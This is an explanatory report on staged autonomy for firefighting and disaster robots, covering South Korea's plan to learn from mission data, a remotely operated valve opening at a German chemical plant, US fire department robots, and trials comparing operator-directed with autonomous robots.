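# Staged autonomy for disaster-response robots: from remote operation by emergency crews to learning from mission data

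## What staged autonomy means and why fire services want it

Staged autonomy is a plan for gradually introducing robots into dangerous emergency work. People first operate the robot remotely, and the fire service then lets it do tasks by itself, one at a time, as evidence allows. The usual settings are fires and leaks at chemical plants, refineries, warehouses and battery storage sites, where some crews already drive robots from a safe distance. Some fire services and manufacturers now want to record those missions and train software on the recordings, so that robots can do more of the work by themselves over time. The clearest public version comes from South Korea, where the National Fire Agency and the carmaker Hyundai Motor Group described their plan in early 2026.

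### Why a robot goes in first

A chemical plant stores flammable liquids and pressurised gases close together among steel pipework. Fire under one vessel heats the next, and a vessel that gets hot enough can burst, throwing burning contents and metal well beyond the original blaze. Leaks release toxic gases, some of which, such as hydrogen chloride, also corrode lungs and equipment. *The State of the Art in Ground Robotic Complexes*, a review from Lviv Polytechnic in Ukraine, adds structural collapse to these dangers.

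Crews inside a burning building can hardly see. In Hyundai Motor Group's *Unmanned Firefighting Robot, an embodiment of the 'Safety First' philosophy*, the fire chief Taekhee Lee describes thick smoke, complicated interiors, falling debris, and air tanks that last only a limited time. Firefighters have to turn back while they still have enough air to get out, whether or not they have found what they came for.

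Smoke also accounts for the largest share of deaths. In an interview for *Korea looks to AI, drones, robots to make firefighting safer* (Jung, 2026), Kim Yeon-sang, head of South Korea's National Fire Research Institute, attributed about 40 percent of deaths during operations to lack of oxygen, typically among firefighters trapped and disoriented in smoke. Sudden heat accounts for about another 20 percent, when a room flashes into flame and the temperature passes 800°C. These shares cover all fires and rescues, not only those at chemical plants, and the numbers behind them are small, with 35 Korean firefighters killed on hazardous duties between 2015 and 2024. Hyundai Motor Group (2026), announcing a gift of robots on February 25, cited 1,802 firefighters injured or killed over a decade, nearly all of whom must have been injured, given the 35 deaths.

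Sometimes a site is too dangerous for anyone to enter. After a fire in August 2026 at a military battery store in South Chungcheong Province, about 210,000 unexploded lithium batteries remained inside, at risk of overheating and starting new explosions. Jhoo (2026) reports in *Nature-inspired 'vine robot' reaches where firefighters cannot after battery facility blaze* that firefighters stayed out for nearly two weeks and a lightweight inflatable robot inspected the site in their place.

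A fire service can accept losing a robot, and engineers can build one to withstand heat that would kill a person. The Korean machine sprays itself with about 40 litres of water a minute through 24 fine nozzles. In Hyundai Motor Group's *Robotic Technology for Safety*, the machine's engineers say this keeps the air around its body at about 50°C when the surroundings are at 500 to 800°C.

But a remotely driven robot already provides most of this protection. Why, then, should anyone want it to act by itself?

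Fire services want staged autonomy partly because radio links can fail. The same engineers fitted a transmitter that reaches more than 5 kilometres when nothing stands in the way. In eleven underground test sessions, they report smooth control with the robot one basement level down and 130 metres away in a straight line. Steel and concrete weaken radio signals, and chemical plants have plenty of both. A robot that stops receiving commands becomes an obstacle in a corridor unless it can drive itself back out. Remote driving also occupies at least one trained operator per robot, when a fire service has the fewest to spare.

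Hyundai Motor Group argues that robots able to find their own way through a fire could greatly reduce how often firefighters face danger. This is true only where autonomy lets the robot do something that remote driving cannot, since a remote operator is already out of danger. Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *「消防技術戦略ビジョン」の公表* (2026), a statement of research priorities, includes robots and drones as a way to widen the area in which crews can act.

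### Four stages and one valve

If a fire is burning beside a row of storage tanks, a robot may have to open the valve that feeds the water sprays above them. To do so, it must find a way through the pipework, recognise the right valve, grip the handwheel, turn it, and stop when the valve is open. The four stages of autonomy differ in who perceives, decides and acts.

Under *remote operation*, also called teleoperation, a person does nearly all of the task. The operator watches the camera picture, identifies the valve among the surrounding pipes, chooses the route, and commands every movement through a radio link or cable, including each partial turn of the valve wheel. The robot supplies the images and the physical force. If the link fails, the operator can no longer control the robot, so even at this stage it needs a *fallback*, a safe action such as stopping or retreating that it takes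 when its link, sensors or software fail.

*Assisted operation* keeps the person at the controls and adds software to help. The software might brake before the robot hits a pipe, build a map as the robot moves, or hold the gripper square to the handwheel while the operator turns it. It now shares the work of perception and a little of the action, but the operator still chooses where to go and what to do there.

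With *supervised autonomy*, the operator marks the valve on a screen and tells the robot to open it. The robot plans a route, drives to the valve, grips and turns it, and checks the result. The operator watches instead of driving, and can stop the robot or take over. Engineers call such a takeover an *intervention*. People still decide whether to open the valve, and the final say belongs to the *incident commander*, the fire officer in charge of the whole emergency operation.

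*Full autonomy* means that the robot chooses and carries out its actions without a person watching each task. If it were told only to protect the tanks, it would have to work out that the sprays matter, that this valve feeds them, and that opening it is wise. The last judgement is the hard one, because some chemicals react violently with water and the wrong valve may send fuel to the fire. The step up from supervised autonomy is larger than it looks because the robot decides what to do as well as doing it.

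Each stage of autonomy applies to a single function, not to the robot as a whole. A robot may drive itself to the tanks while a person aims its water cannon by remote control.

Yokkaichi City's *消防ロボットシステムを構成する単体ロボット* describes a Japanese system of four prototype robots for petrochemical complexes: a flying scout, a ground scout, a water cannon with a range of 70 metres, and a robot that carries and lays 300 metres of hose. The scouts look for the fire with thermal cameras, watch where the water lands and pass the information to the cannon. Self-driving is engineered separately, and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications explains how it works on the ground. Before any emergency, engineers drive a robot with a rotating laser rangefinder through the complex to map its buildings, structures and roads. During a fire, the robot compares new laser measurements with the map to find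 its own position. Satellite positioning is more direct, but the metal structures block the signal in places, so the robot switches between satellites, map-matching and a rougher estimate from its wheels and motion sensors.

The ministry acknowledges that map-matching sometimes fails. It would be most likely to fail after an explosion has moved the objects on the map. This autonomy also covers only driving, so a robot that can always locate itself may still be unable to identify which valve to open.

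### What "self-learning" means

None of the self-driving just described requires the robot to learn from its missions. Engineers can program a robot to match laser measurements to a map, and that program does not change from one fire to the next. *Self-learning* means that the robot also improves its behaviour from recorded or new experience.

Learning from mission data usually means training between missions. Engineers bring the recordings back to base, train a new version of the software, test it, and install it before the next call. More rarely, the software adjusts itself during a mission, for example by changing the robot's grip after a handwheel slips. The difference matters for safety because engineers can test software trained between missions before the robot uses it at a fire, while a robot that learns during a mission may finish with behaviour that nobody has examined.

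Training produces a *policy*, the learned rule that determines the robot's next action from its sensor data. For the valve, the policy takes in camera images and the arm's position and outputs a small arm movement, repeating this until the wheel has turned. The most direct way to get a policy is to show the robot what to do. A *demonstration* is a recording of the sensor data and commands while a person operates the robot through the task. *Imitation learning* trains the policy to reproduce the person's actions in those recordings. Interventions can also serve as training data, and they are especially informative because they show what a person did just when the robot was going wrong.

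Remote operation is an appealing starting point because it can produce training data during ordinary work. When a crew drives a robot to a valve and opens it, the recording, if one was made, can serve as a demonstration for the robot to learn from. However, a policy trained on clean handwheels in a drill yard may fail on a bent one covered in soot. Researchers call this difference between the training situations and those the robot meets in use *distribution shift*. Some shift is to be expected, since no two chemical fires are alike.

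### The Korean plan

The Korean robot is a six-wheeled electric vehicle with a water cannon, infrared cameras and a hose reel. Hyundai Rotem, Hyundai Motor Group's defence and rail company, adapted it from its unmanned military vehicle, the HR-Sherpa. Crews first used the robots at a real fire on January 30, 2026, at a factory in Eumseong. In February, Hyundai Motor Group gave four of them to the National Fire Agency. Two went to special rescue units in the capital region and in Yeongnam in the south-east, and the other two were for the provincial fire services of Gyeonggi and South Chungcheong. Gyeonggi, which has since named its robot FIRO, is one of two regions chosen for pilot operation, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Gyeonggi Fire Department Deploys 'FIRO', Its First Unmanned Fire-Fighting Robot*.

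For now, a remote operator receives live video and has full control of these machines' driving and firefighting, while onboard software recognises terrain and obstacles to reduce the risk of collisions. The base vehicle can also drive autonomously, but the maker describes the firefighting version as operated by a person.

In a statement dated March 3, Hyundai Motor Group (2026) said the robot's "core value" was its role as a "data acquisition platform" that digitises disaster scenes. It plans to make the robot more advanced through machine learning on data such as smoke volume, fire scale and temperature. The company, the agency and the National Fire Research Institute envision "a fully autonomous system" that, once deployed, would assess the situation, analyse the fire's origin, set priorities and work out the most efficient way to put the fire out. Seung-ryong Kim, then the agency's acting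 commissioner, said that the robot would "collect and learn from real-world operational data" in places where firefighters cannot go.

The agency is seeking funding for this, at least for machines. In January 2026, it set out ten strategic tasks for AI and advanced technology, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Firefighting Goes AI... Drones Gather Data, AI Analyzes*. In February, Kim told reporters that the agency had planned to deploy 36 unmanned firefighting robots between 2027 and 2030 and was considering as many as 100, the same newspaper reported. Financial News' *National Fire Agency Proposes 371.3 Billion Won Budget for Next Year* (2026) reports that the agency requested 10.8 billion won for nine unmanned firefighting robots and 16 billion won for 40 four-legged robots in 2027. It also requested 4.5 billion won for a new joint project with the police and the coast guard to develop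 and field-test AI that detects, assesses and acts on hazards by itself. The budget had reached the National Assembly's plenary session by December 3, and Edaily's *소방청 내년 예산 5949억…미래대응기금도 2조 투입* (2026) listed more high-tech equipment among its purposes.

The agency has announced numbers of robots, sums of money and an end goal, but has said much less publicly about how it will reach that goal. Its public statements give no date by which the robot should do any particular task by itself, and no criterion for handing a task over, such as a number of successful trials or a tolerable failure rate. There is also little mention of supervised autonomy, the stage at which most of the difficult handovers would happen. The maker's engineers present driving assistance as a step towards the "fully autonomous" robot and leave out what comes between.

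The statements do not specify who owns the recordings, how long anyone keeps them, or who may see footage that could show injured people or the inside of a private factory. They also leave open which data the robots record. The examples given are smoke, fire scale and temperature, but imitation learning also needs the operator's commands. Kim's "operational data" may well include these commands. It is unclear, too, whether "learning" at disaster sites means training afterwards on data the robot brought back or updating the software while the robot is inside.

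The people closest to the robot have been fairly cautious. Lee, the fire chief, warned that conditions at a real fire could differ from those the designers had in mind. In an earlier test of the prototype, the robot was dragging its hose into an underground car park when the hose caught in the wheels of a parked car, damaging the valve at the hose connection. People were on hand to see what had gone wrong, and the engineers replaced the trailing hose with a reel that unrolls as the robot moves forward.

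### What the plan has to assume

The Korean plan may eventually include dates and criteria. Any plan of this type depends on three claims being true.

One requirement of staged autonomy is that crews can do useful work through a remotely operated robot. The approach begins with recording real missions, and commanders will not keep sending in a robot that gets stuck at the door. If the remote work is not useful, there is also little reason to automate it.

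Another is that those missions yield usable training data. Even supporters have some reason to worry about this. Kim (2026), in *전북도, 재난현장 누비는 AI로봇 개발한다*, reports on North Jeolla Province's bid for a 48-billion-won disaster-robot test centre, to run from 2027 to 2031. The case for the centre is partly that Korea's existing facilities mostly test robot hardware, which makes it hard to obtain data from chaotic, changing disasters. The province was still seeking the funding in August. The National Fire Research Institute has more than 50,000 data samples for training software to detect victims, but recognising a person in smoke is a different skill from driving to a valve and turning it, and needs different recordings.

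The remaining claim is that engineers can show enough reliability before each handover. This is demanding because the fire service would need separate evidence for every function it hands over, and would need it before the robot does the job alone at a real fire. Driving safely through a smoky warehouse is little evidence that a robot can open a valve, and opening a valve in a drill yard is only slightly better evidence that it can open another one beside a burning tank.

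## Reports from real emergencies: what remotely operated robots have done

Crews have used remotely operated robots to do useful work in places too dangerous for people. In the best-documented recent case, a robot opened a valve beside a reactor that might have exploded. Most other accounts are short and come from people who built, bought or commanded the machines, so it is hard to tell how well the robots usually perform.

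### Opening a valve at a German chemical plant

Two weeks after a fire in November 2024 at a chemical plant in a major German industrial region, a damaged reactor turned out to contain a highly explosive gas that a shock could set off. The plant stopped production, and everyone had to stay about 200 metres away. The plan was to reduce the risk of an explosion by feeding an inert gas into the reactor, which required turning a valve next to it by at least 45 degrees. If a sensitive condensate had formed inside, turning the valve could itself set off the explosion.

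Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues (2026) give a first-hand account of the mission in *Lessons from the Field*. Their group at the Technical University of Darmstadt adapted and drove the robot. Regional emergency services led the task force, and the local and plant fire brigades handled logistics and safety on site.

The valve was about 1.5 metres above the floor on the upper level of a burnt building, where part of the floor might collapse and the air might contain hydrochloric acid. The staircase was so narrow that a robot could hardly drive up it. The emergency services' own robots were too big and heavy, so the team chose a Telerob Telemax Hybrid, a tracked robot with an arm. It is compact enough for people to carry up a stairwell, but Lichtenfeld and colleagues do not describe how it got upstairs. If people carried it, they had to go well inside the 200-metre radius, and the robot spared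 them only the last and most dangerous part of the job.

The team rehearsed on a similar valve in a different building. The robot had to stand back from the reactor and any debris around it, so its arm had to reach about a metre. Raising the robot on its flippers, the short movable tracks that help it climb, would have given it that reach, but it might have tipped over and ended the mission. The company's locksmith shop therefore made an extension for the arm with a loop of metal rope at the tip. A rigid gripper has to grasp a lever precisely and follow an exact arc to turn it, but the rope had some give, so the operators could pull the lever even if the robot stood slightly in the wrong place. They marked the tip with yellow tape so it was visible in poor light, and fixed the tool firmly to the gripper because dropping it on the reactor could have caused an explosion.

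The operators worked from a raised position outside the safety radius, and the radio signal had to pass through two repeaters on the roofs of nearby buildings. Little daylight entered the building, so the operators used the robot's lamps and an extra flashlight on its arm to steer around debris and metal hanging from the ceiling. They had the robot in position after about ten minutes. Pipes and debris got in the way of the arm, but the extension reached the lever and the valve opened.

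A fire brigade drone was supposed to fly inside and give the operators a second view of the valve, but its crew aborted the flight because the radio signal could not get far enough into the building. They used another drone outside to look at a flowmeter, which confirmed that the gas was entering the reactor. The flowmeter reading is unusually good evidence of success for a disaster mission because it does not depend on anyone's opinion of the robot.

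The robot needed decontamination afterwards, and the team had to replace parts because the corrosive surroundings had damaged its seals and tracks. So a single short mission put the robot out of action for a while, which matters for a plan that relies on many missions.

People did nearly all the thinking. They chose the gas, weighed the risk that the valve itself might trigger an explosion, and invented the tool. During the drive, a member of the plant's crisis team watched the robot's camera pictures, confirmed that the operators had found the right reactor and helped them pick out the valve. A robot working alone would have needed the same knowledge of the plant. It would also have had to use a tool made shortly before the mission, without any earlier recordings of its use to learn from.

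Lichtenfeld and colleagues think that automatic driving to a chosen point would have been particularly useful, since the team knew the reactor's position in advance. A better reason for it than speed is that operators who do not have to steer can watch for hazards. Software that warned of a coming tip-over would also have made every move near the reactor safer. The ten-minute drive was slow for such a short distance, but a faster one would have saved only minutes on a job that took days to arrange, judging by a photograph of the valve taken several days before the mission.

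The success is also weak evidence of how well ordinary fire crews would do, because the drivers were robotics researchers who had worked with this machine before and had time to rehearse. A crew arriving at a burning plant at night would have neither that experience nor time to practice.

### Why the mission left so little to learn from

The Darmstadt group had already built equipment that could have helped, but the team took it off the robot before the mission. It was a box of sensors and computers made for this robot, with a laser scanner, thermal cameras and depth cameras. Its software could build maps and assist the driver.

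One reason was that the box sent its data over Wi-Fi, and the team had no time to set up a Wi-Fi link across 200 metres. Nobody could enter the building to place equipment, and its steel-reinforced brick walls severely weakened the signal. Only the manufacturer's own radio could cover the distance. It carried little data and did not accept outside devices, so the operators had only three camera views and a diagram of the robot's joints.

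The other reason was that the box was a laboratory device with no protection against acid, rain or firefighting water. Lichtenfeld and colleagues add that research software is often less reliable than commercial software, which is a serious drawback beside a reactor that must not be bumped.

The radio problem left the operators without a live map or driving assistance, but a sensor box can store its data on board for later retrieval. The robot recorded so little because of the lack of protection. The only recording device was a low-quality dashboard camera, which the team had mounted for documentation. It captured no laser scans, depth images or thermal pictures, and the team had no access to the raw data from the robot's built-in cameras. Lichtenfeld and colleagues also mention no log of the operators' commands. The German mission closely resembled the work that fire services hope to automate,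 but it probably produced no demonstration that a robot could learn from.

About a year later, the researchers went back with a handheld laser scanner and made a detailed three-dimensional map of the building. By then, builders had reinforced parts of the structure, and several vessels and pipes were gone. The map can show a future robot what a burnt plant looks like, but it doesn't record how the lever moved or how the operators corrected their mistakes. The group is also considering collecting pictures of burnt and deformed objects, such as a charred fire extinguisher and a ruined pair of pliers. Recognition software is likely to do worse on such objects because they rarely appear in the images used to train it.

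Lichtenfeld and colleagues propose a cheap, "disposable" sensor module with at least a laser scanner and cameras. It would be worth fitting even when no data could leave the building during the mission. For staged autonomy, the module would also have to record the operator's commands, which would mean either getting them from the manufacturer's closed control system or buying robots that provide them.

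### The Korean robots at Eumseong and afterwards

Hyundai Motor Group's robots had their first real use on January 30, 2026, at a fire in a Eumseong factory that made nappies and wet wipes. The fire started at about 2:55 p.m. and took about 21 hours to put out, according to Financial News' *Fire at Factory in Eumseong, North Chungcheong Fully Extinguished After 21 Hours* (2026). It was hard to approach because the factory was built of sandwich panels, metal sheets with a core of insulation, and the flames had spread to stocks of pulp. In its account of the robot's engineering, Hyundai Motor Group lists 254 personnel, 94 pieces of equipment and six helicopters at the scene.

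Commanders decided to use the robots because smoke and heat inside were still intense three hours after the fire began. The special rescue teams of the capital region and Yeongnam sent robots by air. The company reports only that the robots then advanced through thick smoke and successfully completed their first mission.

That sentence leaves out almost everything that would help in judging the mission, including how far the robots travelled, how long they spent inside, and whether they sprayed water, looked for people or both. Two workers were missing, and one of them was still missing the next morning, as Asia Business Daily's *Smoke Continues as Eumseong Factory Fire Reaches 90% Containment* reported. One of the robot's designers has named searching for people as a main reason for building it, yet the company's account does not mention the missing workers. The robots may have done valuable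 work at Eumseong, but the claim of success comes from their maker, which does not say what counted as success.

The fire service has confirmed less than that. Asia Business Daily's *National Fire Agency Joins Hands with Hyundai Motor for AI Transformation*, reporting a meeting with the agency's acting commissioner ten days after the fire, also describes Eumseong as the robots' first real use, but does not say what they achieved there. It reports that four regional rescue teams received the robots in November 2025, whereas the company places two with rescue teams and two with provincial fire services. At the meeting, the acting commissioner said the agency still had to develop tactics for using the robots together with fire engines and collect "behavioral and spatial data". Crews had taken the robots to a major fire before the agency had settled how to combine them with its other vehicles.

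The company's radio figures come from open ground and test sessions, and nobody has published how the link performed inside the burning factory at Eumseong. According to the company, the special rescue teams train with the robots for at least two hours of theory and four hours of practice a month. Four hours of practice is not much for a machine that crews rarely use in real emergencies, and the company gives no training results, such as how quickly or accurately operators can drive through smoke.

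Asia Business Daily's *Scene from Deployment at Eumseong, Chungbuk Factory Fire Included* describes a promotional film that uses video of the mission. In its account, the company does not say whether the robots also stored their sensor data and their operators' commands.

Korean crews have used firefighting robots again since then. At a car-parts factory in Daejeon in March 2026, where at least eleven people died, more than 500 emergency personnel had robots among their equipment, according to a photo caption in Zuchrinata (2026), in *South Korea*. At a fire that spread through more than 20 tightly packed factory buildings, crews used robots and other special vehicles to fight the fire in hard-to-reach places, according to SBS Star's *Fire Devours Over 20 Factory Buildings in an Instant*.

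The most informative of these later cases is a fire at a lithium battery factory in Dangjin, which crews brought under control in nearly eight hours. According to *Dangjin Lithium Battery Factory Fire Brought Under Control After Nearly 8 Hours*, a report from JOIFF, an international organisation for industrial fire crews, the authorities believe unmanned equipment helped firefighters get through the outside of the building and bring water to the fire sooner. They also believe this kept the fire from engulfing the whole factory.

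This is a fire service's opinion, which makes it more valuable than a manufacturer's. But it covers both the robots and the remotely operated water cannons that crews also used, which can break through walls. Getting through the outside of a building sounds more like the work of the cannons, so it is unclear how much the robots contributed.

By November 2026, the company was describing a settled role for its four donated robots. Crews use them at large fires and at sites that may collapse, to start fighting the fire early and to judge whether rescuers can go in, according to 함 (2026), in *소방관보다 먼저 불길 속으로 들어가는 로봇... 현대차그룹, ‘시슐랭 스타 10선’ 선정*. The article doesn't give the number of missions. Commanders have kept calling for the robots, and the fire agency plans to deploy 18 more over two years, as The Asia Business Daily reports. Repeated use suggests that crews find the robots worth the effort,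 although a fire service that has publicly welcomed expensive equipment also has reasons to be seen using it.

### A robot light enough for damaged batteries

Hyundai says its robot weighs over 2.5 tons. A vehicle like that would have been too heavy for the military battery store that burned in August 2026. Even a four-legged robot was too heavy there, because pressure on a single damaged battery might have set off a chain of explosions.

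Officials turned to a "vine robot" that Yoo Ji-hwan's team at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) had developed with the National Fire Research Institute. The robot is a soft tube that grows forward as compressed air unfurls new material. Because the part already in place does not roll or step across the floor, it puts almost no pressure on whatever lies beneath it. Crews operated the robot from behind blast shields. Jhoo reports that it grew through tight corridors and inspected the whole interior by camera without disturbing any batteries.

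The robot gave the waiting firefighters information that they apparently had no other safe way to get. This is stronger evidence that a robot was useful than its arrival at a fire along with hundreds of firefighters. But the inspection was easier than opening a valve, because the robot only had to look.

Jhoo's article, which the Korea Times produced with the help of generative AI, leaves out when the robot went in, how far it reached and whether it needed more than one attempt. Unlike the German mission, this one produced data that people intend to use. The researchers and fire investigators are submitting it to a programme led by MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, a US research centre, and officials plan to use the findings in safety manuals for battery plants and military depots. The data would be of little help in training a wheeled robot, though, because this robot moves in a completely different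 way.

### Los Angeles and New York

American fire departments have used ground robots for longer, and their experience shows that the work can be ordinary. Los Angeles became interested after the Notre-Dame fire of 2019, when Paris firefighters withdrew from the cathedral and sent in Colossus, a robot weighing 1,100 pounds (about 500 kilograms). The city's fire chief told an assistant chief to find out about it, according to FireRescue1. In October 2020, Los Angeles put its own robot, the Thermite RS3, into service. An operator drives the tracked vehicle by remote control, using live video, and it can deliver 2,500 gallons (about 9,500 litres) of water a minute, according to the Los Angeles Fire Department, or LAFD (2020). The department's charity paid roughly $277,000 for it.

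On the day the department presented the RS3 to the press, it first sent the robot to a fire in a building full of textiles. The robot pushed wet, smouldering debris aside to clear a path for firefighters, KION's *The first firefighting robot in America is here* reports. Although the robot wasn't bought mainly to clear debris, this was a sensible use of a heavy machine that could go where a falling roof might kill someone.

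The record of its later use is patchy. SFV News Portal, a local news site, lists three call-outs in 2021. At the first, a fire in a vacant restaurant in January, the robot waited on standby while an excavator pulled down an unstable wall. At the other two, in a furniture factory and a warehouse, it assisted more than 150 firefighters each time. On December 4, 2025, the LAFD announced in *UPDATE Structure Fire 12/04/2025 INC#0380* (2025) that the robot "will be entering the compromised structure" to put out fire in areas unsafe for crews. The department added that no further updates were expected, so someone counting missions from public alerts could not tell whether the robot went in or accomplished anything.

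Firehouse's *Firefighting Robots* (2026) reports that, after six years, the department most values the robot for taking firefighters out of places they might not survive while still putting water on the fire. This benefit comes from remote operation and does not depend on the robot learning anything.

New York has had less experience with robots. The city's fire department bought some in 2014 to detect hazardous materials but found them too cumbersome, according to IoT World Today's *Spot the Firefighter*. In 2022, it acquired two of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots, mainly for incidents involving hazardous materials. Each cost $75,000, or about $250,000 with added equipment.

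In April 2023, a parking garage collapsed in Lower Manhattan, killing one person and injuring five. Firefighters were already searching inside when their commanders saw that the building was still collapsing. The commanders pulled everyone out and sent in a robot and several drones, as a fire chief explained in West Side Spirit's *FDNY Used Dalmatian Robo Dog, Drones to Gather Info*. The robotics unit happened to be nearby, which a fire service cannot count on.

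City officials later said that the robot had used its thermal camera to confirm that nobody else was trapped and had inspected parts of the structure. A 21-second clip from the scene shows it falling onto its side soon after approaching a pile of rubble. The officials' account and the clip can both be true because the robot can right itself. The mayor had it pushed over at a news conference to demonstrate this, but getting up from a flat floor is much easier than getting up from a heap of broken concrete.

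The New York Times' *Robot Dog’s Work in Garage Collapse Should Quiet Critics, Adams Suggests* (2023) reports that the robot streams its video without recording it, so there is no footage of the search that could settle how well it worked. Albert Fox Cahn, who runs a group critical of surveillance technology, said that he wanted to believe such robots worked in a collapse but needed "more than a couple of soundbites". He was concerned about public accountability, but the lack of footage would also be a problem for an engineer hoping to train a robot on the mission.

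By February 2026, the department had still sent its robot dogs to only one emergency, the garage, according to WABC's *How FDNY is using robots in firefighting* (2026). One mission in more than three years, with no recording, is a very slow start for a plan that depends on mission data. The department has since turned to combining information from different machines. In March 2026, its robotics specialist Mike Leo told a conference that data from drones and ground robots together can give a fuller picture of a complex incident, according to DRONELIFE (2026). Drones are probably better for collecting data, since crews can use them at far more incidents, but aerial recordings contain no data on how to turn a valve.

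### Older missions and how often robots broke down

Disaster robots first drew wide attention after the attacks on the World Trade Center in 2001, when teams sent small tracked machines into gaps in the rubble that were too tight or too hot for people. The robots found no survivors. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, remotely operated robots first entered a reactor building on April 17, 2011, 37 days after the earthquake. A Japanese robot called Quince later surveyed several floors of the damaged buildings. In October 2011, its communication cable failed and the operators had to abandon it inside.

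In *How UGVs Physically Fail in the Field* (2005), Jennifer Carlson and Robin Murphy analyzed such breakdowns using ten studies of 15 models of ground robot. The studies covered settings including the World Trade Center response, two years of regular use, and a series of military field tests. The robots averaged only 6 to 20 hours between failures, and robots in one study failed 35 times in 32 days. Common causes included unstable control systems, short radio range, and too little bandwidth for video.

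Whether this is tolerable depends on how long the mission lasts. If failures occur at a constant rate, a robot that averages 6 to 20 hours between them has a 1 to 3 percent chance of failing during a ten-minute drive like the one in Germany. Hyundai Motor Group's robot can spray for 15 hours on its battery. At the same failure rate, it would have a 53 to 92 percent chance of breaking down at least once in that time.

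Those numbers are more than twenty years old and should not be applied to current machines without new measurements. Designers have dealt with some of the old weaknesses. The Korean robot has airless tyres and a motor in each of its six wheels, and it can keep driving after one or two of them fail. But the company's account gives no average time between failures, so the improvement is hard to measure.

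Radio has improved less than the robots. Carlson and Murphy's 2005 list included short range and low bandwidth. In 2024, the same limits stopped a drone at the German plant and kept the ground robot's operators from using their best software. Better radios exist, but crews still have to set them up quickly, around a building they may be unable to enter, with walls full of steel.

### What the published missions leave out

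Field reports are good evidence that a task is possible. One success in November 2024, with a working flowmeter, showed that a robot driven from more than 200 metres away could open a valve in a burnt chemical plant, which could reasonably have been doubted before then. A single mission can also reveal a problem that designers overlooked, such as a radio that cannot carry a sensor's data or a seal that dissolves in acid, and engineers can act on it without waiting for a second case.

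These reports cannot establish a success rate, because that requires a count of all attempts. Fire services and manufacturers choose which missions to publicise, and failures make poor publicity. Suppose a robot succeeds in half of its missions, and its owners publish every success but only one failure in five. Out of ten missions, the public would hear of five successes and one failure, so the robot would seem to work 83 percent of the time even if every report were accurate. Readers cannot correct for this because the real proportion of unpublished failures is unknown.

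Some robots are considered for an emergency but never used. The German task force rejected several robots as too large before it found one that fit, and Los Angeles kept its robot on standby at the restaurant fire. If a fire service wants to know whether it can rely on a robot in an emergency, it should probably count these cases as failures.

There is also usually nothing to compare the robot with. Nobody knows how far the Dangjin fire would have spread without unmanned equipment, though the firefighters may be right that it saved the rest of the factory. In New York, drones searched the same garage as the robot. The case for the robot is clearest at the German plant and the battery store, where people could not safely do the job and the alternative was to wait or find another machine.

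A fire service could fix much of this cheaply by logging every call-out, including those where the robot stayed on the truck, and recording the task, result, time taken and reason for any failure. The log still couldn't be used to compare robots with firefighters, or remote operation with autonomy, because commanders choose the missions and no two fires are the same.

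## Trials and competitions: how autonomous robots compare with human-operated ones

Staged trials are the best available evidence on whether a robot does as well by itself as it does with a person in charge. Several robots attempt the same task under the same rules, and judges record failures as well as successes, which is not possible in real emergencies. So far, autonomous robots have come close to matching an expert-led team at searching for objects, but there is much less evidence that they can handle valves and fire extinguishers. The team that won a firefighting contest in Beijing in August 2026 used a remote-operation system.

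Trial organisers can give autonomous and human-operated robots the same course and time limit, whereas in real emergencies commanders choose which fires get a robot. Organisers can also repeat the course after engineers change the software, to see whether the new version is better.

### The DARPA Robotics Challenge of 2015

DARPA, the US defence research agency, set up its Robotics Challenge after the Fukushima accident. At the finals in California in June 2015, 23 teams each had an hour to get a robot through eight tasks modelled on a damaged industrial site. The robot had to drive a vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, complete a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. Three teams completed all eight. The winner, from KAIST in South Korea, took 44 minutes and 28 seconds.

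The organisers degraded the radio link once a robot was indoors. A slow connection stayed open at 9,600 bits per second, enough for short commands but far too little for video. The fast connection that carried pictures worked only in one-second bursts, with gaps of up to 30 seconds. A robot that needs a command for every movement has to stand still during such a gap, so teams wrote software that let the robot finish a reach or a few steps by itself.

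The contest shows why some autonomy is useful when the radio link is weak, but we cannot use it to measure how much time the teams lost to blackouts, because all the teams faced the same restrictions and the indoor tasks differed from the outdoor ones.

Operator errors also caused failures. On the first day, the robot from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology fell while getting out of its vehicle because its operators had left out a step. In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (2018), Christopher Atkeson and colleagues concluded that improving how people and robots work together would be the most cost-effective way to improve performance. Their team scored 14 of a possible 16 points over two days without a fall. A human-operated robot's performance in any comparison therefore depends on its operators and their controls, and an autonomous function may look good simply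 because the controls it replaces are bad.

### Sixteen search missions

DARPA's next contest of this kind, the Subterranean Challenge, ended in 2021. Teams sent groups of robots into unfamiliar tunnels and caves to find objects such as backpacks, ropes and mannequins representing survivors. A team led by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tied for the top score and came second on a tie-break.

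Some team members then studied how much their operator had contributed. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) covers 16 missions, 12 of which were used to compare runs with an operator to fully autonomous ones. The other four were earlier, hour-long runs in natural caves, all with an operator. The operators drove robots by hand for only 3.6 percent of the time in those four runs, which suggested that the robots might manage alone.

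For the 12 new missions, the researchers built a course in Brisbane with ramps, stairs, rocks, dark passages and dead ends. They changed the course on each of three days and hid 16 objects in it. Each mission lasted 30 minutes and usually used two tracked robots and one four-legged Spot. The researchers ran the missions in pairs, with the same course and operator for both. The operator could redirect any robot or drive it by hand in the first mission, while the robots explored on their own in the second. The team scored a point for each object it identified correctly and located to within 5 metres.

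| Pair of missions | Objects found with an operator directing | Objects found by robots exploring alone |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first pair | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second pair | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first pair | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second pair | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first pair | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second pair | 16 | 16 |
| Total out of 96 | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues give the second total as 81, but their results for the individual missions add up to 79. The higher figure probably includes two objects that the robots found just after time ran out.

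Three of the six pairs of runs were tied, and one pair accounts for seven of the 11 objects in the gap. On that course, a robot squeezed through a narrow space left by a new obstacle, then stopped exploring because its software generated no further task. The operator, who was not allowed to help, thought that driving it a little way past a chair or marking a couple of points on the map would have been enough. In the same run, a safety observer had to stop a robot that had dragged fence netting into its tracks. Yet in the other pair on this course, the robots alone found as many objects as the directed team. The robots usually did about as well on their own as under an expert's direction, but they could do very badly without a few seconds of help.

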